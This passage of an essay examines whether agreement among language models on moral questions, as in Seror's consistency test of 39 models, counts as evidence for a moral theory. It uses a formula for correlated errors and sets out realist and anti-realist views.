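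Each model first rated five statements from 0 to 5. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives. Then, in each of 160 rounds, the model had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings. The sets differed from round to round and often left out its preferred ratings, so it had to compromise.

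If a model chooses set A when B is also available, it behaves as though it prefers A. If it later chooses B when A is available, no single ranking explains both choices. Contradictions can also involve longer chains, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Economists have proved that choices are free of such contradictions exactly when someone could make them by always picking the option with the highest score on one fixed scale, called a *utility function*.

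No model was perfectly consistent, so Seror measured how close each one came on an index from 0 to 1. He compared each model with 1,000 simulated respondents who chose at random from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 50 of them scored as high as it did.

Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level, two of them also at the stricter 1% level. If every model had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, and seven or more would have passed only about 0.3% of the time, assuming their results were independent. So at least some models probably had real preferences over these answers. The other 32 did not do clearly better than chance, perhaps partly because of the task. Several models chose "Option 1" every time, and one Mistral model wrote that its choice was "just a random selection". One model passed with an index of only 0.333, so passing was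 not very demanding. Seror thinks the restricted menus made the scores artificially low.

Seror then studied how similar the seven consistent models were. He repeatedly mixed samples of their choices and grouped together models whose combined choices roughly fit one set of preferences. Any two models fell into the same group between 24% and 48% of the time, averaging about 30%. He describes this as a shared core, like a common "moral DNA".

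This description is generous because, as Seror notes, two models can make quite different choices that still fit one set of preferences. The measure therefore does not show that they give the same verdicts. Interpreting the 30% also requires knowing how often two random respondents end up in the same group.

He also estimated the seven models' ideal answers to the five statements, and all were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. But random choices would probably also produce estimates near the middle, because the menus covered both ends of each scale about equally. One small Llama model rated all five statements 0 when it could answer freely, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored its first answers. Many of its later choices may instead have been close to random, which would pull the estimates towards the middle.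 Either way, a rating of about 2.5 is neither acceptance nor rejection of the statement, so agreement on it hardly favours any moral theory.

Other studies differ on whether models converge. Ye and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that models generally favour consequentialist reasoning and avoiding harm, and often put fairness first. Kirgis found that models rely on different moral foundations from one another, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. If better reasoning led models towards the moral truth, one would expect the differences to shrink.

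Even perfect consistency would not show that a model was right. A model that always chose whatever caused the most suffering, or whatever earned its developer the most profit, would get the maximum score on Seror's test. Seror says that passing the test is no sign of moral understanding. Inconsistency is more informative, because someone who ranks A above B and B above A has made at least one mistake.

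### Counting models that share training data

Agreement among models is strong evidence for a moral theory only if the models reached their answers independently. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them as assistants in similar ways. Seror suggests that the similarity he found reflects patterns in the training data.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Treat each model's answer as the right answer plus an error. If every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of n answers has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent answers has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the n related ones:

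m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.8, 39 models count as about 1.2 independent sources, because 39 / (1 + 38 × 0.8) = 39 / 31.4 ≈ 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | 7 models | 39 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Adding more models soon makes little difference, because the effective number of independent models, m, can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between models. At a correlation of 0.8, a million models would count as less than 1.25 independent ones.

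The 0.8 figure is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation between models' moral errors without knowing which answers are right, and the correlation between their answers can't be used instead, because models that were all correct would also agree. Researchers could make a rough estimate by checking how often different models make the same mistake in fields where the answers are known, such as history or law. The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair of models, which is unlikely when some come from the same company.

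People's errors are correlated too, since people share an evolutionary history and often a culture. Even if the correlation were only 0.1, the 6,842 participants in Many Labs 2 would count as about ten independent sources. This supports Singer's worry about human verdicts, but it does not make the models more useful. The models' errors probably correlate with people's as well as with each other's, so adding 39 models to a survey may add much less than one new source.

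Researchers would have to reduce the correlation to make agreement more informative. They could train models on text from separate languages and periods, leave out moral philosophy, and vary or omit the assistant training. Agreement on a verdict that was rare in all the training texts would be the most interesting, because copying would explain it poorly.

### If the agreement survived

If dozens of such models, trained on separate bodies of text, all approved of pushing the person off the footbridge under every setting tried, the significance of their agreement would depend on what moral truth is.

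Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and some realists already regard reflective equilibrium as evidence about these truths. These realists could take the models' agreement as evidence that pushing is right and most people are wrong, just as agreement between laboratories that independently measure a physical constant is evidence of its value. But they would have to rule out other explanations for the agreement. If the developers had trained all the models on mathematics problems, the models might have learned to settle any question that contains numbers by counting, and would then approve of pushing whether or not it was right. A realist who thinks pushing is wrong could also say that the models all make the same mistake.

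Anti-realists deny that moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, so on their view the agreement cannot measure such truths. Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. Some anti-realists think that what is right depends on what people would accept after full reflection. On that view, the models' agreement would matter if it predicted what people would come to accept, perhaps after reading the models' arguments. If people read and understood the arguments and still disapproved of pushing, the agreement would only be a fact about the models, and people would have no reason to defer to it. Carlsmith also allows that the equilibrium people would endorse may be contingent, rather than one that every intelligent system would reach.

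The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria look for the point where they parted, which might be their starting judgments, a later revision or the principles they considered, and ask who made the better decision there. Both realists and anti-realists could apply this advice here. Researchers could do part of this by experiment, training the same models again without the mathematics problems and checking whether their answers still favored pushing. If they didn't, realists would lose the evidence against the common verdict, and anti-realists would have less reason to expect people to change their minds.
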